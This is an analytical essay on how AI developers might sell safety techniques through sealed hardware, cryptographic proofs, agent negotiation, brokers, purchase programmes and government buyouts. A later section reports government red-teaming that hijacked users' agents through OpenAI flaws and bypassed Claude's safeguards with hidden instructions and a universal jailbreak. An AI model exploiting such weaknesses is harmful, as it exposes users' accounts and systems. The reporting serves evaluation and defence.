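In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe was the first such test in which each side had a valuable secret. The model was Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers, and came from a reserve set that no model had processed. AVERI, an institute that evaluates AI systems, encrypted the prompts, then decrypted and judged the answers. The design kept the prompts from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a similar test with its own private prompts.

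The protection was weaker than the design required. Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary and would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI agreed to proceed without being able to inspect everything. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation, and the machine was in Google's cloud, so AVERI was relying partly on Google to protect its prompts from Google. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an employer, but the paper discloses these weaknesses.

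None of the pilots was a sale, and all of them involved querying a model that had already been trained. Testing A's method would require training a model inside the sealed hardware, which takes far more computing power than querying one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a paper on building checks into AI chips, warns that auditors may learn too little from one sealed chip, because developers train and run advanced models on large numbers of chips. Trask and colleagues name sealed clusters of chips as the next step. Until those exist, A and B could probably test the method on one of B's smaller models.

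The pilots also took a lot of human work. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing costs. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations to help develop voluntary standards. Those standards might reduce the work, but a competitor's lawyers would probably examine A's first sealed sale at least as closely as Google's lawyers examined the pilot.

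### Cryptographic proof

Cryptography could remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, A might prove that it knows a training method that brings a particular model's rate of false reports below 5%. B would see the claim and the proof, and would have to trust only the mathematics and the software that checks the proof.

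To produce the proof, A would need the model, which B wants to keep secret. They could avoid this by using secure multi-party computation, in which several computers each work on scrambled pieces of the data and none holds enough to read it. A and B would then have to trust the computers' owners not to combine the pieces.

These techniques are still much too slow for training a large model. Cerezo Sánchez (2020), in *Raziel*, cites estimates that proving a program ran correctly takes 100,000 to 10 million times as much work as just running it. At the lower figure, proving a $10,000 training run would cost $1 billion. The estimates are about ten years old and the methods have improved, but in 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still described proofs for AI models as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Cerezo Sánchez nevertheless calls trusted hardware "a risky bet", partly because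 some flaws can be repaired only by replacing the chip. (His company has applied for a patent on the alternative he proposes.)

A proof also covers only the properties that the buyer thought to ask about. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who proves that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses very little petrol. The buyer expects a forklift, but the product is an elephant. Similarly, A could prove that its method reduces false reports without mentioning that it also makes models give up on difficult tasks. An evaluator that can see the whole method is more likely to know what else to test.

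| Arrangement | Who sees A's method before a deal | Who sees B's model | Whom or what they must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration on A's model | Only A | Only B, though A sees B's tests | A, to use the method it is selling |
| Neutral expert | A and the expert | B and the expert | The expert |
| Sealed hardware | Only A, if the seal holds | Only B, if the seal holds | The chip's manufacturer and the software they have checked |
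| Cryptographic proof about a shared model | Only A | Both, since A needs it for the proof | The mathematics and the checking software |
| Secure multi-party computation | Only A | Only B | The mathematics, the software, and the computers' owners not to collude |

### An agreement between two agents

Stephenson and colleagues propose using sealed hardware for the whole sale, including the bargaining. In their model, the seller knows what an invention is worth and the buyer doesn't. Without protection, the seller reveals nothing and earns only what it can make from the invention alone. The sealed sale works as follows:

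1. The seller and buyer each appoint an AI agent inside the sealed hardware. If either refuses, there is no sale.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, which works out its value.
4. The agents bargain over the price, and each decides whether to accept or leave.
5. If both accept, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller together. If either leaves, or time runs out, it deletes the session.

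Write *V* for the invention's value with the buyer's help and *a* for the fraction of this value that the seller could realise alone. A deal adds (1 − *a*) × *V*, and the model assumes that the two sides split this gain equally. The seller therefore receives

*aV* + ½(1 − *a*)*V* = ½(1 + *a*)*V*

so its share of the value is (1 + *a*)/2. If the invention is worth $10 million and *a* is 0.4, the seller gets $7 million and the buyer gets $3 million. Without a deal, they would get $4 million and nothing.

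The buyer in this model is an investor, and the paper's lead author, Matt Stephenson, works at the investment firm Pantera Capital. An investor can help an invention earn more, but a competitor may make it earn less. In the earlier example, bank A made $100 million by keeping its method to itself, while A and B would have made only $70 million combined if they had shared it. That would put *a* at about 1.4, but in the model *a* cannot be higher than 1. Even if the agents could inspect the method in perfect safety, they would find no price that suited both banks.

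The model allows the buyer's agent to get the price wrong. Suppose inventions are worth anything from zero to $10 million, and the seller's correct share is 60%. If the agent's offers can miss the correct price by up to $4 million either way, the buyer breaks even on average. With a budget cap of $6 million, the correct price for the best invention, the buyer breaks even when errors can reach $6 million. But the seller rejects every offer that is too low, so half of the possible sales fail.

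These errors are only in what the agent offers, because the model assumes that the agent knows the invention's value once it has seen it. To value A's training method, B's agent would have to train and test a model, then estimate how much money fewer false reports would earn.

### How valuable a secret the hardware can protect

The companies that run sealed hardware might steal a secret if it were valuable enough. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest splitting it among several providers, so that nobody can read it unless *k* of them collude. Suppose each provider that breaks its seal has a chance *p* of getting caught, independently of the others. The chance that all *k* escape is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, in which case each gets an equal share of the secret's value *V*. If any of them is caught, each pays a penalty *C*. Stealing does not pay if

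(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *V*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) × *C*

Multiplying both sides by *k* and dividing by (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> gives the most valuable secret that the arrangement can protect:

*V* ≤ *k* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) / (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> × *C*

With a 20% chance of detection and a penalty of $10 million, the limit on the secret's value is $2.5 million if one provider can read it alone, about $11.3 million if two have to collude, and about $28.6 million if three do. A method worth $10 million would therefore need a setup in which at least two providers have to collude to read it.

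Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a real system could protect a secret worth up to about $1 billion. They assume there are five cloud providers, three of which would have to collude to steal it, and a 0.5% chance of detecting any one breach. A provider caught stealing would lose a business worth $7.5 billion. They call these assumptions "somewhat ad hoc", and they also assume larger conspiracies are much easier to detect. If each breach is instead detected independently, as in the formula above, the limit falls to about $340 million.

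The penalty would not deter a thief who has no cloud business to lose, such as a foreign intelligence service. Splitting the secret is also harder during a test than in storage, because a machine that trains a model normally needs the whole method. Secure multi-party computation could keep the method split, but it would slow the training down. Schnabl and colleagues point out that running a test on several kinds of sealed hardware makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe, because one compromised machine can leak them.

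### Whether agents know when to talk

In the NDAI model, a seller's agent should reveal everything inside sealed hardware and nothing elsewhere. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models do this. They had ten models act for a seller and answer a buyer's question about an invention. They ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four descriptions of the hardware, for 2,000 runs in total. Claude Opus 4.6, itself one of the ten models, scored the replies from 0 for revealing nothing to 1 for revealing everything.

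| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in sealed hardware | 0.303 |
| It is in sealed hardware | 0.445 |
| It is in sealed hardware, and an attestation check passed | 0.468 |
| It is in sealed hardware, but an attestation check failed | 0.091 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed check than after an unsupported claim that the hardware was sealed. A successful check made little difference on average because seven models revealed more and three revealed less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.57 to 0.16.

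Either kind of mistake could cost A money. The agents revealed a fair amount even when they had no protection, which would give B information for free. They also held a lot back after a successful check, which might stop B's agent from seeing what the method was worth.

The experiment used simulated attestation results and no sealed hardware. This probably matters little, since a language model has no information about its hardware beyond what it is given. Bottazzi and Park's assumption that a model reveals more because it feels safer is less clearly right. Newer models may also behave differently.

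Ordinary software could check the attestation and give A's agent the method only if the check passed, so A would not have to rely on the agent's judgement about security. The agent would still have to be willing to explain the method, and a safe place to talk may not be enough to make it willing. In an earlier trial, Bottazzi and Park had language models play the board game Diplomacy, and those that could negotiate under NDAI rules formed fewer and weaker alliances.

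### Agents that read and forget

A buyer's agent can judge some information just by reading it. Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets*, built a simulated market called the Information Bazaar. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents offer passages of text at set prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages in full and decides which to buy. The market then erases the rest from the agent's memory, so the agent has to answer the question using only the passages it paid for.

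The passages came from 725 research papers on language models, and the researchers prepared 110 questions. In one experiment, an agent could choose from three passages, one of which was certain to answer the question. Agents that could read the passages bought only the right one more often than agents that saw just the titles. The increase was about 18% for Llama 2, 17% for GPT-4 and 5% for GPT-3.5.

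Inspection also produced better answers for the same money. Without it, answers stopped improving after an agent had spent about $50 of the market's play money. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 comparisons it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

The agents made some odd purchasing choices. GPT-3.5 tended to buy two rewordings of the same passage unless the researchers had it argue both sides first. Llama 2 treated low prices as a warning sign, and the order of the passages influenced all three models. These models are old, so current ones may well choose better.

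A seller of safety know-how would face problems that the experiment left out. The papers in the experiment were already public, so nobody had much to gain by stealing them, and sellers had to trust the market's software to erase what the agents had read. B's agent could read A's method and notice an obvious flaw, or discover that B already used the same method, but it could not tell from reading alone whether the method would work on B's models.

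Even an agent that reads everything a seller offers may lack context. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) describes a buyer who thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, but a second fact that puts the first in context lowers it to 20%. If the market rewards sellers for moving the buyer's estimate, a seller who knows both facts will earn more by revealing only the first. Similarly, A could show that its method halved false reports in a test and leave out that all the tasks were easy.

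Their solution is to let the agent buy further information to help it assess the information on offer. Before choosing A's method, B's agent could pay another researcher for evidence that such methods fail on difficult tasks. The agent also remembers what it has bought when making later decisions. In one example, an agent choosing what to eat learns that raw legumes are toxic and that boiling removes the toxins. If it used the second fact only to assess the first and then forgot it, it would overlook boiled legumes and choose rice, which is less healthy.

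Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that an ideal agent would choose this procedure in advance over any other that lets it use only the information it has paid for. They have also built a working server for such a market. But somebody has to know the missing context and be willing to sell it. If A has kept its method secret, it may be the only company that knows where the method fails.

### Committing to forget

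A buyer's promise to forget is useful only if the seller can believe it. *Conditional Recall* explores this with an imaginary pill that makes people forget whatever they choose, and that others can see them take. In one example, a spy wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB pays through an intermediary before it checks the list. If it wants the list, it keeps it and the spy keeps the money. If it doesn't, it has to take the pill to get its money back from the spy.

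The spy could take the pill too, which would prevent him from selling the same names to someone else. Most sealed evaluations do not prevent this kind of resale. A specialist could sell a dataset to B and delete its own copy inside sealed hardware, if it could show that it had no other copies. A could not do this with a training method it still used.

The pill stands for an AI agent in sealed hardware that deletes its memory. The comparison fails once a person is involved, because an engineer at B who reads A's method to check the agent's work will remember it. A buyer in *Conditional Recall* also remembers taking the pill, so B would know that its agent had looked at A's method and rejected it.

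*Conditional Recall* also discusses using information only once. A could apply this idea by charging to train B's model without disclosing the method. B would send its model into the sealed machine, which would train it with A's method and return only the trained model. B would have to come back with its next model, so A could charge every time. An ordinary licence for a training method does not give A this control. But B would depend on a competitor for part of its training, and its engineers could not fix that part if something went wrong.

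### What the result gives away

The buyer learns something valuable from a successful test, even if the test is perfectly sealed. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Revealing only that it had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have helped competing programmes avoid dead ends.

Suppose fixing false reports is worth $10 million to B. B could look for its own fix at a cost of $4 million, but it puts the chance of success at 30%, so it expects to lose $1 million and doesn't try. A sealed test then shows that A's method works on B's model. B now knows that a fix exists and raises its estimate of its own chance of success to 60%. It now expects to make $2 million from doing the research itself, so it will pay A no more than $8 million. If the talks fail, B will start the research. A could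 charge for the test to cover some of its own loss, but B would be paying before it knew whether the method worked.

Detailed results give away more. If the method helps most with long tasks, B may guess what kind of examples A added to the training. B could also write a test program that reads the training records and hides information about them in its results. If A's secret is the order of three training stages, three yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, because there are only six possible orders. A therefore has to check B's tests and limit what leaves the machine.

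Other users of sealed hardware already restrict its output. Government Digital Service's *using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot that added random noise to combined totals and hid any result below five. These measures make it harder to learn about one person in a large dataset, but they would protect A less well because A's secret is the whole method, not one record among many. If B saw only a pass or fail instead of a full set of scores, B would get fewer clues about the method but would also learn less about its value.

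B may learn more about the method from the treated model than from anything else in the test. If B could keep the model afterward, B could compare its weights before and after the treatment, or train other models on its answers. A would therefore want the machine to delete the treated model unless B bought the method. If A sold treatments instead of the method, B would have to receive the treated model, and might learn enough from it to stop paying.

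The test also creates risks for B. If A sees the score, A learns how often a competitor's models misreport their work, so B may insist that only B receive the score. B then has a record that a fix worked on its own model, which makes it legally riskier to turn the fix down.

Sealed hardware might also help A sell its records of failed experiments, which are otherwise very hard to advertise without giving them away. Suppose A enters a list of 200 failures and B enters 30 experiments that it plans to run. The program finds six matches and shows both sides only that number. If each experiment would have cost $100,000, B could save up to $600,000 by buying the six entries. The other 194 failures and 24 plans could stay secret. B could add experiments it never meant to run to find out what A had tried, but an automatic charge for every match would make this expensive. B would still have to trust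 A that the experiments had failed.

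## Could a broker or a public buyer stand in for the market?

Developer B can learn from a sealed test that developer A's method works, but the two companies still have to find each other, agree on a price and keep their promises. A broker could help with some of this. A government could also buy the method and give it to everyone, and then A and B would not need a deal.

### What a broker does

A broker can find partners, judge quality, hold the secret, set a price and enforce the terms. The information paradox makes only judging quality and holding the secret necessary. B can't judge A's method without learning it, so someone else has to, and that person then holds A's secret. Ordinary markets need the other three jobs too. Estate agents, for example, find buyers and suggest prices for houses, which buyers can inspect for themselves.

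Asking for a partner can be risky, even though one should be easy to find when there are only a few developers. If B asks around for a way to stop false reports, its competitors learn that its models have this fault. A broker could collect requests and offers in confidence and introduce only the companies that match. It could also privately ask the seller for its lowest price and the buyer for its highest. If A would accept as little as $4 million and B would pay up to $5.4 million, the broker could propose $4.7 million. But each side has a reason to misstate its limit, so some worthwhile sales would still fail.

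| Job | Does the paradox make it necessary? | How to pay for it | What to forbid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding partners | No | Commission on sales | Telling others who is looking for what |
| Judging quality | Yes | Fixed fee, whatever the result | Owning shares in either company |
| Holding the secret | Yes, unless sealed hardware does it | Fixed fee, with a penalty for leaks | Using the method or passing it on |
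| Setting a price | No | Fixed fee | Telling one side the other's limit |
| Enforcing terms | No, though the risk of resale makes it useful | Fee for each inspection | Keeping part of any penalty |

A commission is a reasonable way to pay a broker for an introduction, but a bad way to pay one for testing whether the method works. At 10%, a broker would earn $500,000 from a $5 million sale if it reported that the method worked, and nothing if it reported a failure. A and B could instead split a fixed fee and pay it before the test. They could also hire one firm to make the introduction and another to run the test.

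An evaluator that has seen A's method also can't help drawing on it when advising A's competitors. A and B might therefore forbid the evaluator to work on the same problem for any other developer for two years. With so few developers, that could rule out most of its possible clients, so it would charge more. Existing outside evaluators could not easily fill this role. METR is free to publish its analysis of Anthropic, which makes it a more credible auditor but less suited to keeping secrets.

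### Charlie Miller's attempts to sell a flaw

The closest working precedent is the trade in software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Once a buyer knows where a flaw is, it can write its own exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and has no need to pay.

*The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes attempts to sell two software flaws by Charlie Miller, a security researcher who had spent five years at the US National Security Agency. Miller explained that even a vague description can reveal a flaw. If the seller mentions that a flaw first appeared in a particular version of a program, the buyer can compare that version with the one before and look for the flaw in the changes.

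A demonstration is not much safer. If the seller attacks its own computer, the buyer can't be sure the seller hasn't rigged it. If the seller attacks the buyer's computer, the buyer can record how the attack works. Miller suggested the two meet in person. The buyer would install the software from its own discs on the seller's machine, and the seller would attack that machine through a cable and then take the machine home. He conceded that this would be slow and expensive, and that a seller with very advanced hardware could still cheat.

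Miller found his first flaw, in a common Linux program, in the summer of 2005. He could not offer it to anyone until July 2006, when his former employer finished checking whether it was secret. A friend whose company had government contacts then took it to several agencies in return for 10% of the price. One organisation offered $10,000. Miller asked another for $80,000, and it agreed so quickly that he suspected he had asked for too little.

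The buyer's one condition was that the exploit work on a particular version of Linux, which it did not yet do. Miller handed it over so that the buyer could try to adapt it. Two weeks later the buyer still had no answer, and Miller had not been paid and no longer had sole possession of the secret. He posted a hash of the exploit on a public mailing list so that he could later prove he had it first. He then accepted $50,000, payable whether or not the exploit worked on that version, and received a cheque about six weeks after first offering the exploit.

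The friend found the buyer, and his contacts gave Miller some credibility, but the friend did not test the exploit or hold it until the buyer paid. Miller wrote that the sale took place "in spite of the market mechanisms in place".

Miller's second attempt at a sale failed. In January 2007 he helped an acquaintance try to sell a flaw in Microsoft PowerPoint, which he guessed might be worth $50,000 to a government or $20,000 to a company. He received offers as low as $5,000 and agreed to sell it to a foreign security company for $12,000. Before they completed the sale, he learned that Microsoft had fixed the flaw, 24 days after the acquaintance discovered it. Miller had been ready to send the exploit before receiving any money. He concluded that sellers badly needed trusted third parties, which could also bring buyers and sellers together.

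### How purchase programmes verify, pay and disclose

Some researchers already sold to programmes that regularly bought flaws. These were quicker and safer but paid far less than Miller thought possible elsewhere. One such programme, the Zero Day Initiative, is now part of the security company Trend Micro. A researcher sends it the details of a flaw. According to the Zero Day Initiative, its staff then confirm the flaw in their own laboratory, make an offer, and pay promptly if the researcher accepts.

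The programme then tells the software's maker about the flaw and allows four months for a fix. Meanwhile, Trend Micro writes a filter that protects its own customers. When the maker releases a fix, the programme publishes an advisory that credits the researcher. If the maker takes too long or refuses, the programme publishes some details.

A researcher who uses the programme reveals the flaw before seeing an offer, which is the risk Arrow described. Reputation probably makes this risk tolerable. The programme buys flaws regularly, and researchers would soon send them elsewhere if it used them without paying. A cheated researcher can also publish the flaw, making it worthless. Miller called this "mutually assured destruction" because the researcher also ends up with nothing.

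The programme has paid out more than $50 million since 2005 and disclosed over 15,000 flaws, including some that its own staff found. It published 1,741 advisories in 2024, down from a record 1,913 the year before, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Looking Back at the Trend ZDI Activities from 2024*. It also paid over $3.5 million that year for 148 flaws at its Pwn2Own hacking contests, an average of about $24,000 per flaw. Zero Day Initiative's running list, *Upcoming Advisories*, has listed 697 flaws that the programme had not yet made public.

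The Zero Day Initiative is a buyer, not a neutral broker, and it can earn money from the software flaws it buys without keeping them secret forever. Trend Micro's customers pay to be protected early. In 2024 they received the initiative's filters an average of more than 90 days before the software makers released fixes for everyone.

Software makers also pay for reports of flaws in their own products. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* describes an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, the first that Google devoted to AI. Researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000.

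### Where the likeness to safety techniques ends

A similar programme could buy safety techniques from outside researchers, give subscribing developers a 90-day head start, and then publish the techniques. It would work less well than the trade in flaws, mainly because techniques are much harder to check.

The programme's staff can verify a flaw by installing the software, running the exploit and seeing whether it takes control. One success proves that the flaw exists. To verify a training method, they would have to train models with and without it and compare the results. The comparison takes hundreds of tasks if the failure is common and hundreds of thousands if it is rare. Even then, the result might not carry over to a subscriber's model. The buyer in Miller's first sale faced a small version of this problem, and spent more than two weeks trying to find out whether a working exploit would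 also work on another version of Linux.

The sellers also differ, because an independent researcher usually loses nothing when a software maker fixes a flaw. Developer A would lose part of its advantage over B when the programme published its method, or sooner if subscribers got early access. The programme would therefore suit specialists and academics better than leading developers.

Publishing a safety method also puts less pressure on the recipient than publishing a software flaw. When the Zero Day Initiative publishes an unfixed flaw, the software's maker has to worry that attackers will use it. If a programme published A's training method, B could ignore it without facing any new attack. The closest match to software flaws is jailbreaks and other faults in released models, which a buyer can reproduce and a particular company has to repair. A purchase programme for AI would probably be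 better at spreading knowledge of faults than knowledge of how to fix them.

### Government institutes as evaluators

Government AI institutes seem well suited to judging quality because they don't sell models and, since taxpayers fund them, don't need a commission. American officials who disclose a trade secret without authority also risk losing their jobs and going to prison, a stronger deterrent than most private brokers could create.

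In August 2024 the US institute signed separate agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that set out how the institute would get access to major new models before and after release. The institute and each company would also do joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies, working closely with its British counterpart. The announcement gave no terms for payment or confidentiality.

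In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic described what they had shared with the two institutes, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the AI Security Institute. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reports that the institutes' researchers had access to models, classifiers and training data. OpenAI gave the British institute unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without safeguards, internal policy guidance, and access to the models it uses for safety monitoring. Anthropic gave both governments access to Claude at different stages of development and to its system for detecting jailbreaks.

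The American researchers found two new flaws in OpenAI's products. OpenAI's engineers had thought other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. But the researchers combined them with a known way of hijacking AI agents and took over another user's agent in half of their attempts. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could reach and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in.

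The government researchers found several ways to get past the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude with hidden instructions. They also found a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of forbidden request. Anthropic considered this jailbreak so serious that it restructured its whole system of safeguards instead of patching the weakness. The company said that deeper access had helped the researchers find more sophisticated flaws.

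These results show that competing developers will let the same public body examine material they would be unlikely to show each other, but they are not evidence that techniques passed between the developers. NIST's announcement provides for giving OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their own models, but not for passing findings to other developers, and CyberScoop's account doesn't describe any such transfer. Other developers could read the companies' public descriptions of the flaws, which were much less detailed than what the institutes saw.

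The institutes could still pass on some knowledge by using what they learn from testing one company's model to test another's. A researcher who learned from testing Claude that a certain kind of hidden instruction was effective could try something similar on OpenAI's next model. OpenAI would then learn about its own weakness without learning anything about Anthropic's safeguards. A repair is harder to pass on this way, because the institute would have to tell OpenAI how Anthropic had done it.

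An institute could evaluate A's method for a sale if both companies asked it to. It would need enough access and computing power to train B's model with the method. If it used B's computers, B could record what the institute did. The institute would also depend on voluntary cooperation, and A could stop sharing its methods if it suspected they were reaching B without permission. The institute would therefore have to be as strict about secrecy as a private broker.

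### When France bought a secret

A government can also buy the method itself, which could make a sale possible when B could never pay enough. In the bank example, sharing the method with B would cost A $65 million, but B would pay only $35 million. A government could pay A $70 million if cheaper and more reliable agents were worth at least that much to the public.

The best-known precedent is Louis Daguerre's photographic process, which fixed the image in a camera on a silvered plate. He offered to sell detailed instructions to one buyer for 200,000 francs, or to between 100 and 400 subscribers at 1,000 francs each (Kremer 1998, *Patent Buyouts*), but nobody bought them. In January 1839 Daguerre told his partner that people admired the pictures but would have to pay before they could learn the process and judge whether it could stay secret. Potential buyers therefore faced both Arrow's paradox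 and the risk that the process would leak.

The French state then bought the process. Kremer calls this the purchase of a patent, but the documents from 1839 describe something closer to the sale of unpatented know-how. In a speech that Daguerre reprinted in *History and Practice of Photogenic Drawing*, the interior minister told the Chamber of Deputies that no patent could protect the invention, because anyone who learned the process could use it. It therefore had to "belong to all, or remain unknown".

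Daguerre gave the government a sealed written description of his process before signing the agreement. François Arago, a scientist and deputy, had learned the process in confidence and tested it himself. He examined the sealed papers and vouched for them. His committee arranged for the deputies to check the results for themselves on the day of the debate. Arago told them that the pictures formed on copper plates thinly coated with silver, but kept the rest secret until they passed the bill.

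Daguerre and his partner's heir, Isidore Niépce, had asked for 200,000 francs. They received pensions of 6,000 and 4,000 francs a year, half of which would continue to their widows. In return, Daguerre also gave up the secret of his Diorama, a kind of painted illusion. Publication followed quickly, and within months his manual had appeared in a dozen languages.

Arago both judged the secret and kept it, but he was hardly neutral, since he also argued for the purchase. Pictures were also unusually good evidence. A deputy could see from them that the process worked, and didn't need to ask whether it would work in someone else's camera. B would need to ask the equivalent question about a training method.

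Selling to a government carries a risk of expropriation. Eli Whitney had a patent on the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, but local craftsmen copied it and Southern juries would not enforce his rights. In 1802 he sold the South Carolina rights to the state for $50,000. The next year the state stopped paying, sued to recover what it had paid, and had him arrested. Its legislature reversed its position in 1804. A developer selling to a government would want the money in escrow before revealing anything.

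### Kremer's patent buyout

France negotiated the price it paid Daguerre. The economist Michael Kremer proposed setting the price by auction instead, so that officials would have less power to underpay inventors or favour their friends. His plan covers inventions that are already patented.

Suppose A has patented its method, and four companies submit sealed bids of $10 million, $9 million, $8 million and $6 million. The government uses the bids to estimate what the patent is worth to a private owner, then offers A that amount multiplied by a mark-up. If A accepts, the government usually lets everyone use the invention for free. In a few cases, chosen at random, it instead sells the patent to the highest bidder for the second-highest bid, $9 million.

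Kremer suggests basing the offer on the third-highest bid, which is harder to manipulate than the highest. If the third-highest bid is $8 million and the highest is typically 1.25 times that, the government estimates the private value at $10 million. With a mark-up of two, it offers A $20 million. A can refuse and keep the patent. If A accepts and the government has a 10% chance of selling the patent for $9 million, the government's average net cost is $20 million − 0.1 × $9 million, or $19.1 million.

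The random sales give bidders a reason to bid what they think a patent is worth. If the government put every patent in the public domain, no bidder would ever have to pay, so companies would have no reason to study the patents. With a 10% chance of a real sale, a company that bids too much may have to overpay. Bidding too little wouldn't lower the price it pays, because the winner pays the second-highest bid, but would raise the risk of losing a patent worth buying.

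The mark-up reflects the part of an invention's benefit that its owner can't capture. Kremer read the evidence as showing that research returns at least twice as much to society as to the company that pays for it. Removing monopoly prices would raise that ratio to about 2.5. He also guessed that a quarter of research spending wastefully duplicates existing products, which would put the social return on original research at about 3.3 times the private return (2.5 × 4/3). He generally used the cautious figure of two.

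A mark-up also counteracts the unravelling that Akerlof described. Suppose A knows what its patent is worth, while bidders know only that every value from $2 million to $10 million is equally likely. The next table applies Kremer's formula to these figures.

| Mark-up | Bid ($ million) | Government's offer ($ million) | Share of patents that owners sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | Practically none |
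| 1.25 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 17% |
| 1.5 | 4 | 6 | 50% |
| 1.75 | 6 | 10.5 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 100% |

With a mark-up of 1.5, for example, a bid of $4 million leads to an offer of $6 million. Bidders expect A to accept that offer only if the patent is worth less than $6 million. Patents worth between $2 million and $6 million are worth $4 million on average, so they bid $4 million. A mark-up of two brings the best patents back into the market. Kremer notes that this complete recovery depends on all values being equally likely, and that some of the problem could remain if a few patents were worth far more than the rest.

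Collusion is the plan's main weakness. If A bribed three companies to bid $16 million each, the government's offer would rise from $20 million to $40 million. The winner would lose at least $6 million if it had to buy the patent, but the chance of that is only 10%, so a bribe of less than $1 million could cover its expected loss. Kremer's defences include rewards for whistle-blowers, a ban on inventors buying their patents back, and price ceilings based on sales. The government could also sometimes force a company to buy if its bid looked suspiciously high.

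### Why the auction needs a patent

Kremer wrote that his auction would not suit industries with too few bidders or with inventions that patents protect poorly, and unpatented safety know-how has both problems.

Bidders can safely examine a patented invention to value it. But if five developers examined A's secret method, all five could use it. The winner of the auction would gain nothing that the losers lacked, so an honest bid would be close to zero. The government's offer to A, at twice that amount, would also be close to zero.

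Sealed hardware could let bidders see test results without seeing the method, but the random sale would still fail. The winner of a patent can stop everyone else, including the inventor, from using the invention, but the winner of A's secret could not make A forget it and would struggle to prove that A was still using it. Bids would therefore reflect the value of sharing the method with A, which can be much lower than the value of having it alone.

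AI developers would also have a reason to bid too high for a patented method. If A accepted the government's offer, B would usually get the method for free, and a higher bid from B would make A more likely to accept. For major drugs, by contrast, Kremer expected many companies that could manufacture them to compete for the patent.

A single mark-up may be badly wrong for safety methods too. Suppose one method saves developers $1 million in repairs and gives the public another $1 million in benefits. A second method stops models from helping with weapons, and is worth $1 million to developers and $500 million to the public. A buyer using a mark-up of two would pay $2 million for each. That is the right amount for the first method but far too little for the second, because developers' bids would reflect little of its value.

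For industries where the auction won't work, Kremer suggested multiplying sales after the buyout by an official estimate of the benefit per unit. A government could count the tasks AI agents complete with A's method and pay for the harm avoided per task. But, like a patent owner, it would struggle to find out which developers were using the method, and it would have to estimate the harm from accidents that did not happen.

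### Prizes and money in advance

A funder that offers a prize doesn't have to work out what a particular secret is worth. It announces the result it wants and the amount it will pay, and judges test the entries. A government might offer $20 million for a method that halves false reports on several freely available models, provided that the winner publishes it. A can then decide whether the prize is worth more than the advantage it would give up. But the judges see A's method before A is paid, so they need the same restrictions as any other evaluator.

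It is hard to specify the right result for a prize to reward. Kremer's example is a $1 million prize from the Rockefeller Foundation for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that clinics in poor countries could use. The test had to be 99% accurate, take less than 20 minutes, cost less than 25 cents to make and survive six months of tropical storage. A slightly less accurate test that was much cheaper and faster might have done more good, but it would not have qualified. Similarly, a training method that cut false reports by 48% at a tenth of the usual cost would not win a prize that required a 50% cut.

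A looser rule would let judges reward such a method, but would also let them refuse a deserving one. Kremer cites the inventor of the marine chronometer, who had trouble collecting a £20,000 British prize for finding longitude at sea. Kremer also notes that some historians are more sympathetic to the prize's administrators. Governments may also fail to offer a prize for something valuable because nobody in government has imagined it.

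The alternative is to pay for research in advance, as Arrow recommended, and require publication. But Kremer points out that researchers who have already been paid may make little effort, or follow their own scientific interests. He cites studies that found much lower returns on publicly funded research than on private research, though he acknowledges a contrary view. Some public research also has aims, such as defence, that economic returns don't measure.

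Prizes can cost a funder as much as grants. Suppose finding a fix for false reports costs $4 million and has a 30% chance of success. A single team that cared only about its average earnings would need a prize of at least $13.3 million to try. With two equally good teams working independently, there is a 51% chance that at least one succeeds, so each has a 25.5% chance of winning and needs a prize of about $15.7 million. The funder would pay this 51% of the time, or $8 million on average, the same as two grants of $4 million.

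The choice then depends on who should bear the risk. A small research group might be unable to afford a $4 million loss, so a prize would attract mainly developers and rich investors. A grant would let the group take part, but the funder would have to judge its plan and trust its effort. *Prizes vs Patents* notes that no option is ideal in the economist Brian Wright's model comparing patents, prizes and research contracts.

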